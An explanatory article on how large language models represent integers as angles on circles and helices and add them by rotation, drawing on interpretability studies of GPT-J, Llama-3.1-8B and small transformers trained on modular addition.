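# Why rotations on periodic representations suit addition, comparison and carrying

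## What does it mean to store a number as an angle?

A periodic representation stores a number as one or more angles, much as a clock face stores the hour as the direction of a hand. Large language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, hold numbers partly in this form. They develop it while learning to predict the next piece of a text, without anyone building it in. Internally, the models work on vectors, which are lists of real numbers that can also be pictured as points in a space of many dimensions. A model must therefore turn an integer such as 27 into a vector before computing with it. It can do this in more than one way, and the choice affects which operations on the number are simple and which need extra mechanisms.

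### One dimension per value, a line, or a circle

The simplest way to store a number is to give every value its own dimension. The vector for 27 then has a 1 in the position for 27 and zeros everywhere else (a "one-hot" vector). All numbers are equally far apart in this code, so 27 is no closer to 28 than to 90. To add two numbers from 0 to 99 using only this code, a network would need something like a table of 10,000 answers.

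A model could instead store a number as a distance along a single direction, with 27 lying 27 units out and 42 lying 42 units out. Adding would mean laying one length after another, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares to using a slide rule, and the larger number would be the one further along. But small errors would change the answer. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, note that if 120 is stored as a length, an error of 1% is enough to turn it into 121. They also point out that noise in a length would produce near misses, while real models make a different kind of mistake. When a model gets 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833 wrong, it is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. In sums of seven numbers, most of the wrong answers from Llama 3 8B (an open model from Meta with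 about 8 billion parameters) were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100. These errors suggest that the exact answer comes from something other than a line, though the model may still use one somewhere.

A circle is the remaining candidate. Each integer is one equal step further around it, and after a fixed number of steps you are back where you started.

### Period, phase and helix

The *period*, T, is the number of steps after which the code returns to the same point. The *phase* of an integer n is its angle on the circle of period T, equal to 360° × n/T and measured here anticlockwise from the 3 o'clock position. (Most papers use radians and write 2πn/T.) Whole turns don't change the position on the circle. On the circle of period 10, each step is 36°, so 42 steps make 1,512°, which is four full turns plus 72°, and the phase of 42 is 72°. On the circle of period 100, each step is 3.6°, so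 the phase of 42 is 151.2°.

The sum 27 + 15 = 42 gives three numbers to place:

| Number | Phase, period 10 | Phase, period 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 252° | 97.2° |
| 15 | 180° | 54° |
| 42 | 72° | 151.2° |

A vector can hold the coordinates of the point on the circle instead of the angle itself. These are the cosine and sine of the phase, which for 42 on the circle of period 10 are about 0.31 and 0.95. Using coordinates avoids the jump in the angle where the circle wraps around. On that circle, the phases of 9 and 10 are 324° and 0°, which look far apart as numbers, but the two points are neighbours and their coordinates are close.

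A *periodic code* represents n by the cosine and sine of its phase for one or more periods. Each cosine and sine pair is also called a *Fourier feature*, after Fourier analysis, which breaks a signal into waves. Much of the literature uses frequency instead of period, where a high frequency means a short period. On the circle of period 2, even numbers sit at 0° and odd numbers at 180°, so the sine is always zero and the cosine shows only whether n is even or odd.

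A single circle stores a *residue*, written n mod T, which is the remainder when n is divided by the circle's period T (the modulus). The numbers 2, 12 and 42 all sit at 72° on the circle of period 10 because each leaves a remainder of 2. That circle stores only the last digit, so a code needs additional periods, or a line alongside the circles, to hold the whole number.

Circles and a line together make a *helix*: a periodic code plus one direction along which the value grows roughly linearly. With one circle the shape is a corkscrew, going round as it climbs. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, use a generalised version in which several circles share one line. Their formula for the vector of a number n is

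$$h(n) = C\,\left[\,n,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{T_k}\,\right]^{\top}$$

where the matrix C spreads the short list in the brackets over the many dimensions of the model's own vector. With the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 the list has nine entries.

A circle for the tens digit is different from a circle of period 100. Levy and Geva give each decimal digit its own circle of ten points. On the tens-digit circle, 42 is at 144° because its tens digit is 4, and every number from 40 to 49 is at the same point. On the circle of period 100, 42 is at 151.2°, and each further unit moves the point another 3.6°. The circle for the last digit is the same as a circle of period 10.

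### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into *tokens*, pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, so it receives 27 as one token. Mistral 7B, another open model, has one token per digit, so it receives a 2 and then a 7. The model then looks up a starting vector for each token in the *embedding*, a table of learned vectors.

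Each token position has a *residual stream*, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the vector after any layer as the sum of the starting embedding and everything that the components up to that point have added. Because the vector is a sum, it can hold several pieces of information in different directions. For example, a circle of period 10 can occupy two directions and a circle of period 100 another two.

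*Attention heads* carry information from one position to another. A head computes a query from the vector at the current position, and a key and a value from the vector at each position it can draw on. It scores each of those positions by the inner product of the query and the key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries and is large when the two vectors point the same way. The head then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1 and adds the weighted sum of the values to the residual stream at the current position. In "27 + 15 =" the model has to produce its answer after the equals sign, so some heads must bring information about 27 and 15 to that position.

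A *multi-layer perceptron* (MLP) is the layer of neurons that processes each position separately. In the standard version, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries of the residual stream and applies a nonlinear function to it. The MLP then adds a weighted combination of the results back to the stream. Llama models use a *gated MLP*, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums, applies the nonlinear function to one, and multiplies it by the other. A purely linear map cannot perform this kind of multiplication.

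After the last layer, an output matrix turns the final vector into one score, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The model converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. A model that adds correctly gives the token 42 the highest logit.

### Three tests

Testing whether a trained model stores a number as an angle takes care, because its activations have thousands of dimensions and can contain many patterns that don't affect its output.

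A *linear probe* is a linear function trained to read a quantity from a model's internal state. To look for a circle, researchers train one probe to output the cosine of the phase and another to output the sine, then convert the resulting point back into an angle. Levy and Geva did this digit by digit on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In base 10, their probes recovered every digit of a number in 91% and 92% of cases, averaged over all but the first few layers. When they tried to read the whole value from one circle of 2,000 points, they succeeded in less than 1% of cases.

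A successful probe shows that a vector contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues note that a vector can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Plotting how strongly the number vectors vary at each period and looking for peaks gives even weaker evidence. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained a transformer and an LSTM (an older, recurrent type of network) on the same text and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in both. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, linear probes for the residue scored 96 at period 2 and 85 at period 10 on the transformer, but stayed at chance on the LSTM. A peak alone therefore doesn't show that the residue can be read from the vectors.

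To learn what a model uses, one has to intervene on its internal state. *Activation patching* replaces part of the state on one input with the corresponding part from another input and checks whether the output changes accordingly. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this by copying part of the state from a run on "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" and measuring how far the answer shifts from Rome to Paris. Similarly, one can copy part of the state at the token 27 in "27 + 15 =" to the token 31 in "31 + 15 =". If the answer moves from 46 to 42, the copied part was sufficient to convey the number. Patching from "31 + 15 =" into "27 + 15 =" tests whether that part was necessary, and the two results need not agree.

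Researchers can also edit the state directly. Levy and Geva rotated a digit's circle by half a turn inside Llama 3 8B, which ought to shift that digit by 5, changing 375 to 325, for example. The model printed exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. They give a rate of 0.1% for a random replacement, so the circle clearly affects the output, though it is far from controlling it completely. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may hold secondary representations of the number, or may have passed some of the information on before the layer where they intervened.

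*Ablation* removes a component or direction, by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average, to see what depended on it. It is the crudest of the three tests. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching partly because ablation tends to push the model further from its normal states. Both methods can make an important component look less important than it is, because backup components can take over when it fails.

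### From modular addition to general language models

The idea that networks might add with angles came from studying very small networks. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, Liu and colleagues were the first to observe, in 2022, that one-layer transformers that learn modular addition properly also form circular representations of numbers. In modular addition, the count returns to zero when it reaches the modulus, as on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 60 + 70 gives 17.

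Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, then worked out how one such network adds. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all pairs of numbers modulo 113. The inputs were one-hot vectors, which carry no information about the numbers' order or spacing. The trained network nevertheless mapped every number to sines and cosines at five frequencies, with periods of roughly 8.1, 3.2, 2.8, 2.7 and 2.2 steps, and added by composing rotations. Removing any one of these frequencies from the output raised the network's error markedly, while removing everything except the five lowered it.

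The modulo-113 network learned only one task, in which numbers wrap round by definition. General language models learn many tasks, and ordinary addition does not wrap round, yet these models also represent numbers with periodic components. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) mainly studied GPT-2-XL, a general language model with 1.5 billion parameters, after further training on addition. They found strong components with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of many pre-trained models. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, to three other models. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) could reliably recover periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 from Llama-3.1-8B. These periods fit the decimal system, unlike those of the modulo-113 network, which did not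 have to handle decimal digits.

Arithmetic with such a code can involve adding two numbers, comparing them to see which is larger, and carrying a 1 when the digits in one place sum to ten or more. The code need not suit all three operations equally. Adding 15 moves every number by the same angle. But a circle has no first or last point, so a number further round is not necessarily larger. On the circle of period 10, for example, 27 lies at 252° and 42 at 72°. The position of a sum on that circle also doesn't show whether there was a carry, because 7 + 5 and 1 + 1 end at the same point but only 7 + 5 produces one.

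## Why does adding two numbers become a rotation?

The phase of a number is proportional to the number, so when two numbers add, their phases add too. On a circle of period T, the phase of n + m is 360° × (n + m)/T, which equals the phase of n plus the phase of m. For 27 + 15 on the circle of period 10, the sum is 252° + 180° = 432°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 72°, the position of the digit 2. On the circle of period 100, the sum is 97.2° + 54° = 151.2°, the position of 42. Adding 15 to 27 therefore means rotating the point for 27 by the phase of 15 on each circle.

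The shorter periods work the same way. On the circle of period 5, 27 lies at 144° and 15 at 0°, so adding 15 leaves the point at 144°. This is the right position for 42, which leaves the same remainder as 27 when divided by 5. On the circle of period 2, both numbers lie at 180°. Their angles add up to a full turn, which ends at 0°, where the even numbers lie.

But a periodic code holds the cosine and sine of each phase, not the phase itself, so a network can't add the two angles directly. It has to compute the coordinates of a third point from the coordinates of the first two.

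### The angle-sum identities

Write x for the phase of the first number and y for the phase of the second. Turning the whole plane anticlockwise by y takes the point (1, 0) to (cos y, sin y) and the point (0, 1) to (−sin y, cos y). Every other point is a combination of these two, and a rotation keeps the combination intact. The point for the first number is cos x times (1, 0) plus sin x times (0, 1), so it lands at cos x times (cos y, sin y) plus sin x times (−sin y, cos y). It must also land at the phase x + y. Setting the two descriptions equal, coordinate by coordinate, gives the *angle-sum identities*:

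$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y)=\sin x\cos y+\cos x\sin y$$

On the circle of period 100, the point for 27 is about (−0.125, 0.992) and the point for 15 is about (0.588, 0.809). The angle-addition identity for cosine gives −0.125 × 0.588 − 0.992 × 0.809 ≈ −0.876, and the one for sine gives 0.992 × 0.588 − 0.125 × 0.809 ≈ 0.482. These are the coordinates of the point at 151.2°, which is the point for 42, the sum of 27 and 15.

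The same two lines can also be written as a matrix acting on the code of the first number:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos(x+y)\\ \sin(x+y)\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos y&-\sin y\\ \sin y&\cos y\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\cos x\\ \sin x\end{pmatrix}$$

The 2×2 matrix is the rotation by y. It contains only the second number, and the vector to its right contains only the first.

A third form uses complex numbers. If the point at phase x stands for the complex number cos x + i sin x, where i² = −1, then this number equals e^{ix} (with x in radians), and adding phases becomes multiplying:

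$$e^{ix}\,e^{iy}=e^{i(x+y)}$$

Multiplying out the brackets on the left gives the same four products as in the identities. Hanley, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly (2025), in *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!*, use this form deliberately in a version of the programming language Lisp that stores all its data as long vectors. Each entry of an integer's vector is a complex number of length 1, and multiplying two such vectors entry by entry gives the vector of the sum. To subtract, they reverse the sign of every angle in the second vector before multiplying. The amount of work doesn't depend on the size of the integers, whereas an earlier version of the system wrote a number as nested empty lists and added by moving one level at a time.

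### Why rotations and not some other map

So far the circle came first and the rotation followed from it. The argument also runs the other way. Suppose a code assigns a vector v(n) to every integer, negative ones included, and suppose one fixed matrix A takes each vector to the next:

$$v(n+1)=A\,v(n)\quad\text{for every } n$$

Suppose also that no vector is longer than some fixed limit. Then A must act by rotation, except in some directions that it flips or leaves unchanged.

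We can see why by splitting A into pieces that each act in their own direction or plane. Along a single direction, one step can only multiply the vector's component by a constant factor. A factor of 1.01 multiplies the component by about 21,000 after 1,000 steps. A factor of 0.99 makes it shrink toward zero as n rises and grow without limit as n falls. Only 1 and −1 keep the component within bounds whether n rises or falls. A factor of 1 leaves the component the same for all numbers, so it carries no information about n. A factor of −1 reverses the component at each step, which gives the code of period 2 and separates even numbers from odd ones.

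In a plane, a step can also turn the vector. It could stretch or shrink the vector at the same time, but the stretching factor must again be 1, which leaves a pure rotation. In principle, each step could also add a fixed multiple of one component to another, but the length would then grow with the number of steps, which the limit on length rules out. Only rotations and flips can therefore distinguish one number from another. The circles may look like ellipses in the model's own coordinates, but a fixed change of coordinates turns them back into circles. Béla Szőkefalvi-Nagy proved a general version of this result in 1947 that holds even in infinitely many dimensions.

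Neuroscientists have used similar reasoning for grid cells, neurons in the brain that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. *On Path Integration of Grid Cells* (2020) models each movement as a matrix acting on the code for the animal's position, and requires the matrix for two successive movements to be the product of their separate matrices. *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022) starts from the same kind of equation and uses the theory of symmetry groups to derive that the code must be a constant plus sines and cosines. Both papers deal with positions in two dimensions, and steps along the integers are a simpler case.

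The argument does not determine the period. A matrix that turns by 36° per step gives a period of 10, one that turns by 50° gives a period of 7.2, and both satisfy the conditions. Something else must explain why language models tend to use periods of 2, 5 and 10.

A code also doesn't have to look like a circle to satisfy the conditions. In a one-hot code for the last digit, which has ten positions, adding 1 to the digit moves the single 1 to the next position, or from position 9 back to position 0. Every vector has length 1 and the shift is a fixed matrix, so the argument applies and the matrix breaks down into rotations. It turns four planes by 36°, 72°, 108° and 144°, flips one direction and leaves one unchanged, which accounts for all ten dimensions. With 113 positions, there are 56 planes and one unchanged direction. The modulo-113 network of Nanda and colleagues, which received one-hot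 inputs, learned to rely on five of those planes. Sines and cosines were therefore available to that network from the start through a linear map, even though its input didn't look like a circle.

### The straight part of the helix

A helix has one direction along which the value grows, and this part breaks the limit on length. Adding 1 is still a fixed linear map there, as long as the vector also contains a constant entry for the step to draw on:

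$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\ n+1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\ 1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ n\end{pmatrix}$$

This is a shear, the "feeding" piece that the limit excluded. Applying it n times puts n in the lower left corner of the matrix. The matrix for a whole helix has a shear for the line and a separate rotation for each circle, all applied at the same time.

A line can also stay short over a limited range such as 0 to 99, but then its hundred points must sit close together. In practice, the line inside a model may not extend very far. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and looked at the direction along which its number vectors vary most. From 0 to 99, a number's position along this direction rises roughly linearly. When they included numbers up to 360, they found a sharp break at 100, and they conclude that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers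 differently.

### Adding a constant and adding a second number

Everything so far treats the amount to be added as fixed. If a network only ever had to add 15, it could store the right rotations in its weights. On the circle of period 10 the rotation is by 180°, which just reverses the sign of both coordinates. On the circle of period 100 it is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.588&-0.809\\ 0.809&0.588\end{pmatrix}$$

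and this one matrix takes 27 to 42, 31 to 46 and 60 to 75. A purely linear layer can do all of that.

Language models contain components that add a constant. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes attention heads that turn a number or a month into the next one, in models whose parameter counts span almost three orders of magnitude. Once its attention weights are computed, a head applies only fixed matrices to what it copies, so it is well suited to adding 1. *Successor Heads* also reports ten features in the input to these heads, one for each remainder modulo 10. The feature for 2, for example, is present in "2", "32", "172", "February" and "twelve". Ten separate features look more like the one-hot code above than a single circle, so this is good evidence for a shared modulo-10 code but weaker evidence for a rotation.

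In "27 + 15 =" both numbers come from the prompt. On the circle of period 100, the network needs a rotation by 54° when the second number is 15 and by 57.6° when it is 16. It therefore has to build the rotation matrix from the input as it runs, then multiply it by a vector that also comes from the input. The angle-sum identities require four products for each period: cos x cos y, sin x sin y, sin x cos y and cos x sin y. Period 2 needs only cos x cos y because its sines are always zero, so the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 need 13 products in all.

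No linear layer can form cos(x + y) from the codes of the two numbers, because its output is always one quantity that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. Changing the first number from 0 to 5 must therefore change the output by the same amount whatever the second number is. But on the circle of period 10, this change lowers cos(x + y) from 1 to −1 when the second number is 0 and raises it from −1 to 1 when the second number is 5. Better features for each number separately wouldn't help, since the argument holds however the numbers are encoded.

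Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, found this division of labour in a small transformer. They trained it to add modulo 59 when the prompt gives some of the numbers indirectly, as in "b = 17" followed by "b + 19". Attention collects the two numbers at the equals sign, and the vector that enters the final MLP is almost exactly the sum of one vector for each number. Linear probes failed to predict the model's answer from that vector but succeeded after the MLP. When the researchers isolated this part of the network and fed it every pair of numbers directly, it gave the right answer 99.94% of the time. Probes can fail for other reasons, but the two results together are strong evidence that the MLP does the addition.

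### Where the products come from

A gated MLP has a multiplication of two linear readings built into every neuron. In Llama-3.1-8B the first reading goes through the nonlinear function SiLU, defined as

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

It bends the first reading, so one neuron alone gives a distorted product. Two neurons can cancel the distortion exactly, because SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z for every z. The first neuron reads cos x through its gate and cos y through its other reading. The second has the same weights with both signs reversed. Their outputs add up to

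$$\mathrm{SiLU}(\cos x)\cos y-\mathrm{SiLU}(-\cos x)\cos y=\cos x\cos y$$

For 27 and 15 on the circle of period 10, cos x is −0.309 and cos y is −1. The first neuron outputs about 0.131 and the second about 0.178, which add up to 0.309, the product of the two cosines. Eight neurons are enough for the four products of one period. A trained model need not follow this construction exactly, but Feucht and colleagues found neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that read one summand through the gate and the other through the second reading, at least in questions about months, weekdays and hours.

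Other nonlinear units can approximate the products. For example, *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) rewrites the products as differences of squares and approximates each square to within 1/49 using eight ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

The modulo-113 network of Nanda and colleagues has ReLU neurons, and its MLP does produce the right combinations. For each of the five periods, the output matrix reads two directions in the MLP's activations, one for the cosine of the sum and one for the sine. Along the cosine direction for the period of about 8.1, the largest terms were

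$$44.6\cos x\cos y-43.6\sin x\sin y$$

The identity requires two coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and the measured coefficients differ in size by only about 2%. Across all ten directions, a single cosine or sine of x + y accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variation. These figures describe the layer's output as a whole, not which neuron multiplies what.

Turning the result into an answer needs no further products of this sort. For a candidate answer with phase z, Nanda and colleagues' network computes a score proportional to

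$$\cos(x+y-z)=\cos(x+y)\cos z+\sin(x+y)\sin z$$

on each circle and adds up the scores. This is again the angle-sum identity, now with a rotation backwards by z. But the list of candidates never changes, so cos z and sin z can sit in the weights as constants, and the step is linear. On the circle of period 10, the sum 27 + 15 gives the candidate 42 a score of 1, gives 41 and 43 a score of about 0.81, and gives 47 the lowest possible score, −1. The candidate 32 also scores 1, so this circle alone can't separate it from 42.

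### What happens if a network just sums the two points?

Attention can easily deliver the sum or average of two circle vectors, and it's worth asking how far that gets. The average of the points at x and y is

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{x-y}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{x+y}{2},\ \sin\frac{x+y}{2}\right)$$

The average of the two numbers' vectors on the unit circle points in the direction of their average angle, or exactly opposite when the cosine of half the difference between the angles is negative. Its length is the absolute value of that cosine. On the circle of period 10, 27 is at 252° and 15 is at 180°, so the average angle is 216° and the length is cos 36°, about 0.81.

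The direction of the average gives half the angle the network needs, since doubling 216° gives 432°, which is equivalent to 72°. The average of 1 and 1 points the opposite way, at 36°, and doubling that also gives 72°. Both pairs have sums ending in 2. In general, all pairs whose sums have the same last digit have averages on one line through the centre of the circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this method the Pizza algorithm because the network has to work out which pair of opposite slices the average falls in. They call the method that uses true products the Clock algorithm.

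A network can approximately double an angle without multiplying by using absolute values, each of which two ReLU neurons can compute exactly. For every angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The average of the points for 27 and 15 is about (−0.655, −0.476), so the new first coordinate is 0.655 − 0.476 = 0.179. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives a second coordinate of about 0.673. The resulting point lies at about 75°, 3° from the correct 72°. Neighbouring digits are 36° apart, so the nearest digit is still 2.

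The method fails when two numbers lie opposite each other on the circle. On the circle of period 10, 27 and 12 are half a turn apart, so their average is the centre. The average of 26 and 11 is also the centre, although the first sum ends in 9 and the second in 7, so the average isn't enough to determine the last digit. A second circle can help. On the circle of period 5, 27 and 12 lie at the same point, so their average has full length. The Clock algorithm doesn't have this problem because its result always has length 1.

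Zhong and colleagues found both methods in one-layer transformers that they trained to add modulo 59. With attention fixed to be the same for every input, the network used Pizza. A standard transformer, whose attention weights vary with the input and can therefore help to multiply, used Clock. To check that the first network used Pizza, they kept only one circle of its embedding and compared its scores with the two formulas. The Pizza formula, whose scores shrink as the two numbers approach opposite points, accounted for about 99% of the variation, against about 75% for the Clock formula. The Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, while the Clock network got every sum right with three. Networks switched fairly sharply between the methods as the researchers changed how freely attention could vary.

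Later work suggests that Clock and Pizza networks differ less than they first seemed to. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains that the MLP in Pizza networks doubles the angle by having its neurons together approximate an integral, a result that holds in 150 further transformers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders, and that they differ only in the details of individual neurons.

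The networks in these experiments didn't always learn circles either. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained passed their strict test for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. The argument from bounded vectors applies when adding a constant is a fixed linear map on the code, and a network trained on sums doesn't have to meet that condition.

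### Isn't adding lengths along a line simpler?

Adding two numbers takes far fewer operations when they are represented as lengths on a line than as positions on a circle. A linear layer can add two lengths without computing any products, and this works for every pair of numbers. Ease of addition therefore can't be the whole reason for using rotations.

Noise makes it hard to add numbers accurately along a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors for the numbers 0 to 99, reduced to 50 dimensions, and got an R² of 0.997, where 1 would mean that every point lies exactly on the line. They then added pairs of numbers along this line and took the nearest number as the answer. For sums below 100, they got fewer than 20% right, whereas GPT-J itself gets more than 80% right. The line describes the numbers' rough size well, but the small deviations from it are enough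 to change the answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles to protect against such errors, though they call the evidence preliminary. They compare a line with the complete model, which can also use its later layers, rather than with circles read out in the same way. The comparison is good evidence that GPT-J can't be relying on this line alone. How much circles help depends on how far apart they place neighbouring numbers relative to the size of the noise.

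## Do language models add by rotating?

A general language model learns addition as a by-product of predicting text, and it need not use rotation to do it. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the helix through the layers of GPT-J to see how the model adds, and Feucht and colleagues found a small group of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that add on several circles at once. Both studies give strong evidence that the models use the circles, but their evidence is less conclusive about the rotation itself, the step that turns two points on a circle into a third.

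### Testing the helix by patching

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J, Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-6.9B (an open model about the size of GPT-J) on all 10,000 problems a + b where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. All three models have a single token for each of these numbers and sums. Most of the analysis concerns GPT-J because its ungated MLPs make its neurons easier to interpret.

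After the first layer, GPT-J's number vectors vary strongly at periods 2, 5 and 10. Choosing 100 as a fourth period was partly a judgement call, based on the large size of that component and our base-10 number system. The peaks also depend somewhat on how many numbers are analysed. The peak at period 2 appears with 360 numbers but vanishes with 361, so the argument depends on patching.

The researchers first fitted the nine-entry helix to the model's vectors for the first number. They then patched either the real vector for 27 or the helix's reconstruction of it into prompts such as "31 + 15 =". If the helix contains what the model uses, both patches should raise the logit of 42 by about the same amount. They averaged the rise over 100 pairs of prompts and compared the helix with three other reconstructions of about the same size. One kept the helix's circles but dropped its line, and another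 was a polynomial in the number, up to the ninth power. The third used the first nine directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

They repeated the test on five other tasks. The table gives the rise in the logit of the correct answer at whichever layer gave the largest rise:

| Task | Real vector | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
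|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix achieves 86% of the effect of the real vector, and PCA achieves 73%. The helix does better even though PCA's nine directions capture as much of the variation in the vectors as any nine can, so the helix must capture the part of the variation that matters for adding. The polynomial, a smooth curve with no period, achieves only 37%. Including the line with the circles makes little difference, which fits the earlier finding that GPT-J's line is too imprecise to use for addition.

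A formula with enough free parameters can fit almost anything, so Kantamneni and Tegmark ran several checks. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the resulting helix had no effect on the answer. When they fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in the remaining 20%, it still did better than PCA. They also fitted a circle of period 100 without any number ending in 3, and the missing numbers fell roughly in the right places, with 93 between 89 and 95. Ablating the helix directions harmed addition about as much as ablating the whole vector. The helix is therefore close to sufficient for addition in GPT-J, and something in those directions is necessary.

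On three of the other tasks, PCA does better than the helix. The last one, solving x − a = 0, only requires the model to copy a number, but even there the helix achieves just 68% of the full effect. GPT-J's number vectors must therefore contain information that the helix leaves out. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept this and claim only that the model uses the helix to add, a result that still stands.

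### From two helices to one

GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered from 0, each with 16 attention heads and one MLP. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the final token, the equals sign. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then turn these into a helix for the sum, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits.

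Patching just 20 of the 448 attention heads recovers 84% of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of these 20 mainly bring in the two numbers, five pass the finished sum on to the logits, and four do some of both. The MLPs influence the answer more than the heads do, and patching 11 of the 28 MLPs recovers 95% of their combined effect.

The division at layer 19 is based on how well a helix for a + b reproduces an MLP's output and how much of the MLP's influence reaches the logits directly, without passing through later components. From layer 14 to layer 18, the fit improves and most of the influence is indirect. From layer 19 onwards, the fit gets worse and more of the influence is direct. We would expect this pattern if the earlier MLPs build the sum and the later ones read it out. At some layers, the nine-entry helix for a + b describes the whole state at the final token better than PCA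 with 27 dimensions.

Individual neurons change in the same way. When the researchers replaced all but 4,587 of GPT-J's neurons, about 1% of the total, with their averages, the model still completed 80% of prompts. They then modelled the input to each of the remaining neurons as a weighted sum of a, b and a + b, plus waves in each of the three at the four periods. Each neuron's formula has 27 adjustable numbers and covers 10,000 problems. GPT-J performed about 75% as well with the modelled inputs as with the real ones. The terms in a and b dominate before layer 19, and the terms in a + b dominate afterwards.

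These results show where the sum appears and in what form, but not how the MLPs compute it. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the angle-sum identities, but say that they could not isolate this step. A helix for 42 at the final token doesn't identify the method, because GPT-J stores numbers as helices. Any method that produced 42 in the model's usual form would produce the same helix, including a table of memorised answers. The Pizza method would too, since it also ends at the phase of the sum. GPT-J's ungated MLPs have no built-in multiplication, so they could plausibly use an approximate method of that kind.

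### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

Feucht and colleagues studied the combining step more directly. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ordinary sums of numbers from 1 to 100, along with questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays and hours.

They used *distributed alignment search* to find where the model combines the two inputs. This form of activation patching learns a small set of directions so that copying only those from one prompt to another changes the answer in the intended way. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December, which is two months after October. Just before the MLP in layer 18, copying 8 of the 4,096 dimensions at the final token gave the intended answer 93% of the time. Right after that MLP, copying the starting month mostly stopped working, while copying the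 answer worked 85% of the time. The search found the same change at the same MLP for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition, although they trained it separately on each task.

Each neuron in an MLP writes a fixed direction into the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activity. Only 28 of the neurons in layer 18, about 0.2%, write strongly into the directions that hold the sum (the researchers chose the cutoff by eye). As the sum increases, each of these neurons' activity rises and falls with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and the neuron writes to the circle with the same period.

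Feucht and colleagues then set these 28 neurons to zero, and in a second test set all the other neurons in that MLP to zero. The rest of the model stayed intact both times. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and for the three calendar and clock tasks they cover steps of up to one full cycle:

| Task | Intact | Without the 28 | With only the 28 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 0.5 |
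| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 | 8.3 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 | 14.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 4.2 |

Almost everything that this MLP contributes to addition comes from 28 neurons. But the model still gets 24% of sums right without them, far above chance, so other parts of it must also do some addition. When only these 28 neurons are kept in the MLP, most of the new errors occur when both numbers are large, which suggests that the cutoff missed some neurons with long periods. Reversing the sign of the 28 neurons' activity leaves only 3% of sums correct, fewer than removing them does. This makes sense if the neurons write points on circles, because reversing the sign moves each point to the opposite side and gives the later layers wrong information instead of none.

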